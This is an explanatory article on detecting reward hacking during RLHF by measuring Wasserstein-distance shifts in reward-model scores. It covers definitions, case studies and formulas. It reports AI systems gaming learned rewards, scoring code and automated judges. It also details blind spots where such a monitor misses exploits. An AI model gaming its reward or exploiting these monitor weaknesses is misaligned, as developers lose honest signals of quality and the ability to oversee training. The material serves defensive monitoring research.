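# Detecting shifts in a learned reward signal with the Wasserstein distance, and the thresholds used to flag reward hacking

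## Learned rewards, reward hacking and what a shift monitor does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the policy, by scoring what it does. The policy takes a prompt or a situation and produces a response or an action, a scoring rule assigns that output a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game, a short program can supply the reward because a win is easy to check. Nobody can write such a program for "give a helpful answer", so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgements and use its scores in place of those judgements.

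A policy can come to score well on a learned reward model without doing what its developers wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. The damage can take a while to show, so engineers also look for warning signs in the scores themselves, and one proposed sign is a shift in their distribution. A monitor uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far recent scores have moved from a stored set of earlier ones, and raises an alarm when the distance reaches a threshold.

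### Training a reward model and a policy

For language models the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, lay out its two stages. The first starts from a set of prompts, each with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

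exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero, and a 3 from one reward model is not comparable to a 3 from another.

In the second stage, the policy, usually a language model already trained to imitate good answers, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, to maximise the score minus a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities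 over responses differ from the starting model's.

The developers want the true reward, but the reward model's score is only a proxy for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the proxy's weakness to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and there the score may no longer reflect quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

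The proxy can be inaccurate even on inputs similar to its training data. One of the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained picked the preferred response in only 61.5% of evaluation pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calls the true reward an idealisation, which studies approximate with separately written tests, expert review or other imperfect measures.

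### Scoring by length

Longer answers are a classic example of reward hacking. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human preference labels. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the average reward rose by 0.82. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain came from higher rewards within bins, and the rest came from the policy writing longer answers. The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare. In a second run, where a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

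Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without the reward model, using a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The researchers acknowledge that these judges may themselves prefer longer answers.

More recent models also give longer answers after training against a reward model, but the effect on their benchmark scores is mixed. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, against a current reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, the larger model's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller model also improved on that benchmark, but on a second one, AlpacaEval,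 its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for long answers, the larger model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the extra thousand tokens had apparently not been needed for the higher score.

The flaw can also be narrower than a bias toward length. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case that OpenAI made public in April 2026. A reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it learned to mention them. Developers then used those outputs to train further models, which also mentioned such creatures excessively.

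### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising or maintaining the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws, so that the true reward falls or does not rise with it. This definition is broad because published definitions disagree about whether the true reward has to fall and, if so, below what baseline.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking, which applies to a pair of reward functions and does not involve the training run. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot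 that cleans the other two rooms gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable.

Unhackable pairs are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that only trivial ones exist, such as those with a constant reward, when the comparison covers all stochastic policies. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, so the label is useless for judging a particular run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy performs well or badly. I think the pointwise definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has a similar problem, because it requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward for some state and action,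 which a given policy may never reach.

 That definition picks out an error in the proxy, whatever the policy goes on to do.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from two awkward cases. Suppose someone trains a policy on the true reward with its sign flipped. The true reward falls, but hardly anyone would speak of hacking, because the flipped reward was never a reasonable proxy. Or suppose training yields mediocre answers that nobody would call bad. Somewhere between mediocre and nonsensical there has to be a line. They settle both cases by reference to a base policy, meaning the behaviour that the designers had in view, or had data on, when they built the reward. The definition has two parts:

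- A proxy is reasonable if its scores correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

Their traffic simulation illustrates both parts. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. But a policy that maximised average speed had autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. An RLHF experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. True reward fell from 16.37 for the base policy to 9.16 for the policy trained on the proxy without any penalty.

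Other definitions of reward hacking are broader and don't require quality to fall below some earlier level. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, applies the term in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) to models that exploit bugs in scoring code or subvert the set-up of a task. NIST, the US standards agency, speaks of unintended solutions that provide a high reward. Wahi gives a case that meets these broader definitions but not the stricter one. A revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge favoured, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

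Whether an alarm is correct can depend on the definition of reward hacking. Li and colleagues describe the growth in the length of their models' answers as severe reward hacking. Suppose the benchmark scores stand in for true reward and the untrained model for the base policy. Under Laidlaw's definition, the larger model then did not hack its reward, because it improved on both benchmarks, and the result for the smaller model depends on which benchmark is used. An alarm during the larger model's training would therefore be correct under Li and colleagues' definition but false under Laidlaw's.

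Reward hacking also covers several mechanisms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting learned rewards, exploiting test suites, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against combining them into one rate. A monitor on reward-model scores is most relevant to the exploitation of learned rewards.

### The monitor in five steps

The design comes from drift detection, the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with detecting changes in the distribution of streaming data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, describes a general scheme of retrieving data from the stream, reducing it to the features that matter, computing a dissimilarity and testing whether it is significant. For reward scores, the scheme has five steps.

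1. **Log the raw scores.** The monitor records what the reward model outputs for each response, before the training algorithm transforms it. Li and colleagues, for example, used an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Scores treated in this way average zero in every group, so a general rise in reward would vanish from the log.
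2. **Store a baseline window.** This is a set of earlier scores that the operator takes as normal. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on drift detection, distinguishes a fixed reference window from one that slides along with the stream.
3. **Fill a current window.** The monitor collects the most recent scores, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive.
4. **Compute a distance.** The Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which scores must move to turn one window's distribution into the other's.
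5. **Compare it with a threshold.** At or above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches a change sooner and produces more false alarms, a trade-off that *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) sets out for drift detectors in general.

Similar monitors already exist. The software package rlwatch, which monitors training runs, includes an alarm described in its documentation, *Reward hacking proxy*. After a warm-up period, the alarm freezes a baseline for the variance of the rewards. It warns when the current variance exceeds three times that baseline and issues a critical alert at six times. It can also test whether the scores have split into two clusters. The documentation reports no trial against known cases of hacking. Future AGI's *Reward Model Drift in LLMs*, a vendor's guide, recommends comparing a frozen reference window with a sliding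 current one using two statistics, and suggests adding the Wasserstein distance when the tails of the distribution matter.

No published study appears to test the Wasserstein version, with a stated threshold, against labelled cases of reward hacking. The relevant evidence comes from general research on drift detection and from reward-hacking experiments that used other signals.

Developers use a shift monitor in the hope that exploitation will change the pattern of scores before anyone sees the damage. Training already produces scores at every step, whereas human ratings are slow and expensive. The rlwatch documentation plausibly suggests that scores may spread out or form two clusters when a policy first finds an exploit, because only some responses use it. A policy that games the reward slowly would instead push the mean steadily in one direction, and rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes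 a separate alarm for that case. An early sign would be useful because true reward can collapse suddenly, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

Shifts in the scores are hard to interpret because successful training changes them too. In most uses of drift detection, nothing changes while the system is healthy. A research group at the Technion in Israel, for example, monitors the rewards of an already trained agent for a fall after its environment has changed. During training, however, a policy's scores should change, because the aim is to raise them.

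The size of a reward shift may reveal little about its cause, as two runs by Singhal and colleagues show. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, nearly all of it through length. On a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, it rose by 0.89, and more than half of that gain was unrelated to length. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between two means, so it would have been at least 0.82 in the first run and 0.89 in the second. The two reward models use different scales, so these figures can't be compared with each other, but a monitor with a low enough threshold would have raised an alarm in both runs.

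## What the Wasserstein distance measures on reward scores

The Wasserstein distance comes from a question Gaspard Monge asked in 1781 about how to move a pile of soil into a pit of equal volume but different shape with the least effort. Leonid Kantorovich restated the problem in terms of probability in 1942. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) recounts this history and lists other names for the distance, such as earth mover's distance and Mallows' distance.

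The Wasserstein distance (W1) measures how far reward scores must move along the reward scale to turn the baseline window's distribution into the current window's. It is the smallest average distance that achieves this, with each score weighted by its share of the window.

### Formulas and a worked example

If the two windows hold the same number of scores, W1 takes a few lines of arithmetic. Sort both windows, pair the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and average the absolute gaps:

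W1 = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n,

where the x's are the sorted baseline scores and the y's are the sorted current scores.

If the baseline scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the current window is 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, the gaps between the sorted scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4. They add up to 6, so W1 is 6/5 = 1.2. The mean also rises by 1.2, from 3 to 4.2. For a current window of 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, the gaps are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so W1 is 0.4, although the mean is still 3.

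Matching scores in sorted order gives the smallest total distance because, whenever a plan moves the lower of two scores to the higher destination, swapping the destinations never increases the total. For example, moving the baseline's 1 to 9 and its 5 to 2 gives a total distance of 8 + 3 = 11. Swapping the destinations moves 1 to 2 and 5 to 9, which reduces the total to 1 + 4 = 5.

Windows of different sizes need a more general formula, based on quantiles. The quantile at level u, written Q(u), is the score that separates the lowest fraction u of the window from the rest, so Q(0.5) is the median. W1 is the average gap between the two windows' quantiles over all levels:

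W1 = ∫ |Q_baseline(u) − Q_current(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1.

W1 is also an area. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a window, F(t), is the fraction of its scores at or below t. Plotted for real data, it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, and W1 is the area between the two staircases:

W1 = ∫ |F_baseline(t) − F_current(t)| dt, over all scores t.

The documentation for the *wasserstein_distance* function in SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, gives this formula alongside the transport-cost definition. With finite windows the area is a sum of rectangles, and *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) illustrates how each rectangle corresponds to one move of the transport plan. In the example with 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, the staircases are 0.2 apart between scores 1 and 3, and again between 5 and 9. The first rectangle has area 0.4. The second,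 which corresponds to the top score's move, has area 0.8, so the total is 1.2 as before.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) sketches a proof that these formulas agree. The distance between two scores is the length of the interval between them, so the average distance between paired scores under any plan can be found by taking the share of pairs that straddle each value t and adding up these shares over all t. If 60% of baseline scores but only 40% of current scores lie at or below some t, then at least 20% of the pairs must straddle t under any plan. Adding up these minimum shares gives the area between the CDFs, so no plan can have a smaller average distance. Pairing by quantile achieves this minimum because all the pairs that straddle a given t cross it in the same direction. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal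 CDFs*, reach the same result by treating the pairing as a statistical dependence between two variables and showing that perfect positive dependence minimises the average distance.

Pairing scores by rank ignores which prompt produced which score. Suppose five prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the baseline and later score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The scores changed by an average of 2.4 points per prompt, yet W1 is 0 because the two windows contain the same numbers. A policy that got much better on some prompts and much worse on others could therefore leave W1 close to zero.

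### How W1 relates to the mean

W1 can never be smaller than the change in the mean. To see why, take any pairing of baseline scores x with current scores y. The average of y − x is the change in the mean, however the scores are paired. The average of |y − x| is at least as large as the absolute value of that figure, because taking absolute values first stops rises and falls from cancelling. This holds for every pairing, including the cheapest, so

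W1 ≥ |mean of current scores − mean of baseline scores|.

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) states the same bound for credit scores and similar ratings, using W1 to compare groups of people.

The two sides are equal when the differences between matching quantiles don't cancel. De Angelis and Gray prove this for the case in which every quantile of one distribution lies above the matching quantile of the other. The equality still holds if some quantiles don't change and the rest move in the same direction, as in the example with 2, 3, 3, 4, 9.

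W1 equals U + D, where U is the average upward movement of the quantiles and D is the average downward movement, both taken over all levels. The change in the mean is U − D. For the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, U is 1.2 and D is 0. For 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, both are 0.2, so the mean stays the same while W1 is 0.4.

Becker and colleagues recommend a split of this kind because the total distance does not show direction. They trained a model to predict credit risk, with and without the borrower's sex as an input, and measured the gap between women's and men's scores among good borrowers using a rank-based form of W1. Removing sex reduced the gap from 0.083 to 0.048. Of the original gap, 99% disadvantaged women, while 93% of the remaining gap favoured them. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.32), but the total alone would not have shown this possible reversal.

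If training raises scores without lowering any quantile, D is zero and W1 equals the gain in mean reward. In the WebGPT run by Singhal and colleagues, for example, W1 would have been exactly 0.82 if no quantile fell, and any plot of average reward already shows that gain. W1 provides information beyond the change in the mean only when some quantiles rise and others fall. It then exceeds the size of that change by twice the smaller of U and D.

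A change in spread is one such case. If scores are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles while their mean stays the same, W1 is about 0.80 of the original standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, rlwatch's warning level of three times the baseline variance corresponds to a W1 of about 0.58 of the original standard deviation.

During training, however, the mean usually rises as well, and the rise can hide a change in spread. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then their mean rises by 0.5 and their standard deviation grows to 1.2. The wider spread alone would give a W1 of 0.16, and the rise alone would give 0.5. Together they give only 0.501, because almost every quantile still moves up. Subtracting each window's own mean before computing W1 recovers the 0.16. A monitor can therefore track the mean and the centred W1 separately,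 with little extra computation.

W1 also limits how far other averages can have moved. Panaretos and Zemel give a second formula for it, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein representation, which uses functions of the score whose output never changes by more than their input does. W1 is the largest difference between the two windows in the average of any such function. The score itself is one of these functions, which proves the bound on the mean again. The score capped at some maximum is another, so a W1 of 0.05 guarantees that the mean capped score has moved by at most 0.05.

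A small W1 does not guarantee a small change in the share of scores above a cut-off, because many scores can cross the cut-off by moving only slightly. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score at least 3, and half of all answers score 2.99. If those answers rise to 3.01 and the other scores stay the same, the share kept rises by 50 percentage points, while W1 is only 0.01.

### Pass/fail rewards

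Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The two CDFs then differ only between 0 and 1, where their gap is the difference in pass rates, so W1 equals that difference. In one of SciPy's examples, the values 0 and 1 have weights of 3 and 1 in the first distribution and 2 and 2 in the second. Treated as rewards, these give pass rates of 25% and 50%, and W1 is 0.25.

When rewards are pass/fail, the Wasserstein distance measures only the change in pass rate, because the pass rate fixes the entire distribution. In Wahi's study, a revised prompt that gamed an automated judge gives a W1 of 0.569, and a real improvement of the same size would give the same value.

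### Units, normalisation and rescaling

W1 is in the units of the reward. A value of 1.2 means that scores moved by 1.2 points on average, and whether that is a lot depends on the reward model. Dividing W1 by the standard deviation of the baseline scores gives the normalised distance. The baseline 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a standard deviation of 1.41 (dividing by n), so the distances of 1.2 and 0.4 become 0.85 and 0.28. The sample formula, which divides by n − 1, gives a standard deviation of 1.58 and normalised distances of 0.76 and 0.25. The two formulas differ this much only because the windows are so small.

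The *Customize Data Drift* page of Evidently AI's monitoring software documentation lists a "normed" Wasserstein distance as the default for numerical data with more than 1,000 entries, but doesn't specify the divisor. Anyone comparing values between tools needs to check it, because different divisors behave differently. Becker and colleagues divide by the full range of possible scores, which works for a score confined to a fixed interval. Reward-model scores usually have no fixed range, and an observed range grows with the outliers that a monitor should catch. In the example with 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, scores in the two windows run from 1 to 9, so W1 divided by the range is 0.15. Replacing the 9 with 90 raises this value only to 0.20, whereas the distance divided by the baseline standard deviation rises from 0.85 to 12.3.

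One extreme score in the baseline inflates the standard deviation and so shrinks the normalised distance. If the baseline were 1, 2, 3, 4, 50, its standard deviation would be 19, and a rise of 1.2 in every score would give a normalised distance of 0.06 instead of 0.85. For pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation depends on the baseline pass rate, so a rise of two percentage points gives a normalised distance of 0.04 if the baseline is 50% and 0.20 if it is 1%. If every baseline response failed, the standard deviation is zero and the normalised distance is undefined.

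Adding a constant to every reward score in both windows leaves W1 unchanged, and multiplying all the scores by a number multiplies W1 by that number's absolute value. The normalised distance stays the same in both cases, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor as W1.

W1 can be misleading when the reward scale changes between the windows. Suppose the developers retrain the reward model, and the new version scores the five baseline responses 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. These scores imply the same preferences as the old ones, but if the stored baseline still holds the old scores, W1 is 10 even though the policy hasn't changed. Rescoring the baseline responses with the new model would remove the error.

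A nonlinear transformation of the scores changes W1 even when it applies to both windows and preserves the order of the scores. Some pipelines map scores to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), which reduces the difference between scores of 5 and 9 from 4 points to less than 0.007. Becker and colleagues warn that someone could hide a disparity by stretching and shrinking a scale like this. To prevent it, they replace each score with its rank in the population before computing W1. This makes the result independent of the scale but discards how far a score lies beyond all the others, which may be the most informative part of a sudden exploit.

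### Comparison with KS, PSI and KL

Three other measures are common in drift detection, and each treats the size of a move differently from W1.

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic** is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs:

KS = max |F_baseline(t) − F_current(t)|, over all scores t.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance uses the same two curves as W1 but takes the greatest vertical gap between them instead of the area. Kolmogorov proposed the test based on this distance in 1933, according to *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025). Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, connect both measures within a wider family of tests.

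The **population stability index (PSI)** sorts scores into bins. With b the baseline's share of scores in a bin and c the current window's share,

PSI = sum over bins of (c − b) × ln(c/b).

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. KL(current‖baseline) averages ln(current density / baseline density) over the current scores, and KL(baseline‖current) swaps the roles. A drift monitor would apply KL divergence to the distribution of scores, which the KL penalty in RLHF does not do.

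Two simple changes bring out the differences. Start from baseline scores with a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one change, every score rises by 0.2. In the other, a random 2% of scores jump by 10 and the rest stay where they are. Direct calculation gives these values:

| Measure | Every score rises by 0.2 | 2% of scores jump by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
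| KS | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| PSI, ten bins with equal baseline shares | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| KL(current‖baseline) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| KL(baseline‖current) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

W1 is the same in both columns because it multiplies the share of scores that move by the distance they move, and 100% × 0.2 equals 2% × 10. A monitor that records only W1 therefore can't distinguish a slight general improvement from a small group of responses with extremely high scores. In a window of 500 scores, a single faulty score that is 100 points too high also adds 0.2 to W1, as much as either change in the table.

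A related distance, called W2, is the square root of the average squared distance. It is 0.2 for the general rise and about 1.1 for the 2% jump, so it does distinguish them. But the one faulty score would raise W2 to about 4.5, making it even easier for a glitch to trigger an alarm.

KS can't exceed the share of scores that moved, so it is at most 0.02 when 2% of scores jump, even if those scores jump by 1,000. It would therefore easily miss an exploit that few responses use, however large their scores. The advantage of this limit is that the faulty score in a window of 500 can change KS by only 0.002. KS also reaches its maximum of 1 once the score ranges of the two windows no longer overlap, while W1 keeps growing as they move apart.

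For an ordinary shift in the mean, the choice between W1 and KS matters less. Cheng, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *On Matched Filtering for Statistical Change Point Detection*, simulated 40 sequences of 800 independent normal values whose mean rose by 0.25 standard deviations partway through. They slid a pair of adjacent windows along each sequence and scored the detections by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With 50 values per window, KS was slightly ahead, at 0.53 against 0.51. W1 scored higher with 100 values (0.78 against 0.70) and with 150 (0.89 against 0.86). Reward scores during training are not independent draws from two fixed distributions, so these figures show only that neither measure has a large advantage on a simple shift.

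PSI depends heavily on where the bins end. With ten bins, the scores that jumped by 10 fall into the open-ended top bin with the ordinary high scores, and PSI is only 0.003. Adding an eleventh bin for scores above 5 would raise it to about 0.22, because the normal baseline has almost nothing there. In a real baseline window that bin would probably be empty, which makes PSI infinite unless the software replaces the zero with a small number. PSI also stays the same when scores move within a bin or when the bins are reordered, so it doesn't measure how far scores moved.

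KL divergence has similar trouble with regions that one window doesn't cover. The value of 0.90 in the table comes from scores around 10, where the baseline density is tiny but not zero. With real scores, a monitor has to estimate that density, and the result depends on how it does so. The other direction, KL(baseline‖current), is 0.02 for both changes, so it separates the general rise from the 2% jump no better than W1 does. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) preferred the Wasserstein distance because it is symmetric and still works when two distributions don't overlap. They applied it to numerical summaries of an agent's behaviour, not to its reward scores alone.

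KL detects fine detail better than W1, which Becker and colleagues note is insensitive to small wiggles in a distribution. They compare scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with scores whose density ripples up and down k times over the same interval. W1 is 1/(2πk), which is 0.16 for one ripple and 0.016 for ten, because scores need to move only a short way to smooth out a narrow ripple. KL(rippled‖even) is 0.31 however many ripples there are. A policy that settled on a few stock answers could produce a similar pattern, with its scores bunched around a few values close to the old ones. W1 and KS would hardly change, but KL or PSI with narrow bins could detect the shift if the windows were large enough to fill the bins.

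Together, W1 and KS indicate how far scores have moved. The area between the two curves (W1) can't exceed their greatest gap (KS) multiplied by the width of the region where they differ, so W1 divided by KS is a lower bound on that width. The ratio is about 2.5 for the general rise and 10 for the 2% jump. With finite windows, both values include some sampling noise, so the ratio is informative only when both are clearly larger than they would be if the distribution had not changed.

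## Computing the distance on a stream of rewards

A shift monitor needs raw scores because later processing can hide a shift. Code for PPO, for example, may subtract the KL penalty before logging the score. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, an increase in KL divergence from 2 to 12 cancels a gain of 0.5 in the raw score. Normalising scores within each group of responses hides more, because it removes changes in spread as well as any general rise, so W1 can detect only a change in shape.

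The log should also record the prompt, the training step and the version of the reward model. If the reward combines several scores, each one needs its own column.

### The algorithm

The monitor sorts the baseline once. It keeps the current window both as a queue in order of arrival, to identify the oldest score, and as a sorted list, to compute the distance quickly.

```
B = sorted baseline scores
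s = standard deviation of B
Q = empty queue
S = empty sorted list

for each new raw score r:
    add r to the end of Q and insert it into S
    if Q holds more than n scores:
        take the oldest score from Q and delete it from S
    if Q holds n scores and a training step has just ended:
        D = area between the CDFs of B and S
        if D / s >= threshold: raise an alarm
```

To find the area, the program merges B and S into one sorted list and adds up the rectangles between the two CDFs, one for each pair of neighbouring values.

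Finding the place for a new score among 1,000 sorted scores takes about ten comparisons, and the merge passes over each list once. Sorting both windows from scratch would take time proportional to n log n, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *Streaming Sliced Optimal Transport*. Either method takes negligible time compared with generating the responses with a language model. One calculation per training step is usually enough, because the policy changes only between steps.

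In a window of n scores, replacing one score changes the current CDF by 1/n, and only between the old score and the new one. W1 therefore changes by at most 1/n times the distance between those two scores. In a window of 1,000, replacing a score with one 4 points higher changes W1 by at most 0.004.

For very large windows, a program can replace the sorted list with a quantile sketch, a small summary of a stream from which any quantile can be estimated. Nguyen uses the KLL sketch, which collects scores in a short list. When the list is full, the sketch sorts it, keeps every other score, doubles the weight of those it keeps and moves them to the next list, which it processes the same way. With a list size of k = 200, a sketch of ten million scores stores at most about 640 of them. If the scores lie within a fixed range, the expected error in W1 is at most proportional to 1/k, so a sketch suffices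 when k is large enough to make this error small compared with the threshold.

A KLL sketch can't delete old scores, so it doesn't directly support a sliding window. A monitor could instead keep one sketch for each training step and merge the most recent ones. A window of 1,000 scores takes up only about 8 kilobytes, so it doesn't need a sketch.

### WATCH, a published procedure

Faber, Corizzo and colleagues (2022), in *WATCH*, describe a complete Wasserstein detector for general time series. It processes the data in small batches and compares each batch with a reference set D that grows over time:

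1. Add batches to D until it holds a minimum number of points.
2. Compute the distance of each batch in D from D as a whole. The threshold is the largest of these distances multiplied by a constant, ε.
3. Compare the next batch with D. If the distance is within the threshold, add the batch to D and recompute the threshold.
4. If the distance exceeds the threshold, record a change, discard D and start a new reference with the current batch.

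D also has a maximum size. According to the paper's text, once D is full the detector drops the oldest points to make room for new ones, but in the pseudocode it stops adding points. The difference matters when scores change slowly. If the detector drops old points, the reference follows the scores, and a drift that never exceeds the threshold in any one batch can go unnoticed. If it stops adding points, the reference stays fixed once D is full, so the drift accumulates.

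Faber and colleagues tested WATCH on 38 single-variable series in which people had marked the changes. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. With default settings, WATCH scored 0.570, below the 0.658 of a baseline that never reports a change. With the best settings from a search, it scored 0.898, the highest of the methods compared. A developer can run such a search only on data with known changes, and labelled examples of reward hacking are scarce.

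WATCH did poorly on a runner's log, with an F1 of 0.671 even after tuning, while a rival method scored 1.000. One of the log's two variables, total distance covered, always increases, and Faber and colleagues blame it for many false alarms. Mean reward also tends to rise throughout a successful training run, so WATCH might well raise repeated alarms there too. After each alarm it would treat the new scores as normal, including any that came from an exploit, and it couldn't raise another alarm until D had refilled to its minimum size.

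### The noise floor

Two finite windows from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so W1 is above zero even when nothing has changed. The noise floor is the expected value of W1 in this case.

Suppose both windows hold n independent scores, and let F(t) be the true share of scores at or below t. The observed share in one window has variance F(t)(1 − F(t))/n, so the gap between the two windows' shares has variance 2F(t)(1 − F(t))/n. For large n, the gap is roughly normal with mean 0, and the average size of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. W1 is the area formed by these gaps, which gives

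noise floor ≈ (2/√π) × (1/√n) × ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt.

For normally distributed scores, the integral is about 1.61 standard deviations. The noise floor is therefore about 1.82/√n standard deviations, which is 0.18 for n = 100, 0.058 for n = 1,000 and 0.018 for n = 10,000.

The large-sample step uses Donsker's theorem, a standard result that Panaretos and Zemel cite, which describes how a window's CDF fluctuates around the true one. *Nonparametric Inference Based on Expected Order Statistics* (2026) shows, without a large-sample approximation, that the expected distance between one window and its true distribution is at most the same integral divided by √n. For two windows of normal scores, the argument gives an upper bound of 2.28/√n, which is consistent with the estimate of 1.82/√n.

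A larger baseline lowers the noise floor, but the size of the current window limits the gain. For m baseline scores and n current ones, all normally distributed, the scaling that Ramdas and colleagues give for unequal samples leads to a noise floor of about 1.29 × √(1/m + 1/n). With a current window of 1,000 scores, increasing the baseline from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the floor from 0.058 to 0.043. An unlimited baseline would lower it only to 0.041.

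Ramdas and colleagues also point out that, when the rewards have not shifted, the behaviour of distances like W1 depends on the unknown distribution F, unlike that of KS. The 1.82 for normal scores becomes 1.53 for scores spread evenly over an interval and 1.13 for pass/fail rewards. If the scores have very heavy tails, the integral can be infinite, and the noise then falls more slowly than 1/√n.

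### Why reward scores are not independent

Training algorithms often sample several responses to each prompt. These responses tend to get similar scores, high if the prompt is easy and low if it is hard, so eight responses to one prompt carry less information than eight responses to different prompts.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With 8 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so 1,000 scores estimate the mean only about as precisely as 222 independent ones.

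The loss of effective sample size is smaller for W1, which depends on whether each score lies above or below each value t. If scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, these above-or-below outcomes have a correlation of 0.33 at the median and less in the tails. Over all values of t, 1,000 correlated scores are equivalent to about 356 independent ones. This raises the noise floor from 0.058 to about 0.10, assuming that the two windows contain different prompts.

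If both windows contain the same prompts, the differences between easy and hard prompts largely cancel, and the floor falls to about 0.05 under the same assumptions. An operator who estimates the noise by randomly splitting the baseline scores in half can therefore underestimate it for windows with different prompts, because most prompts appear in both halves. Keeping all of a prompt's scores in the same half avoids the problem.

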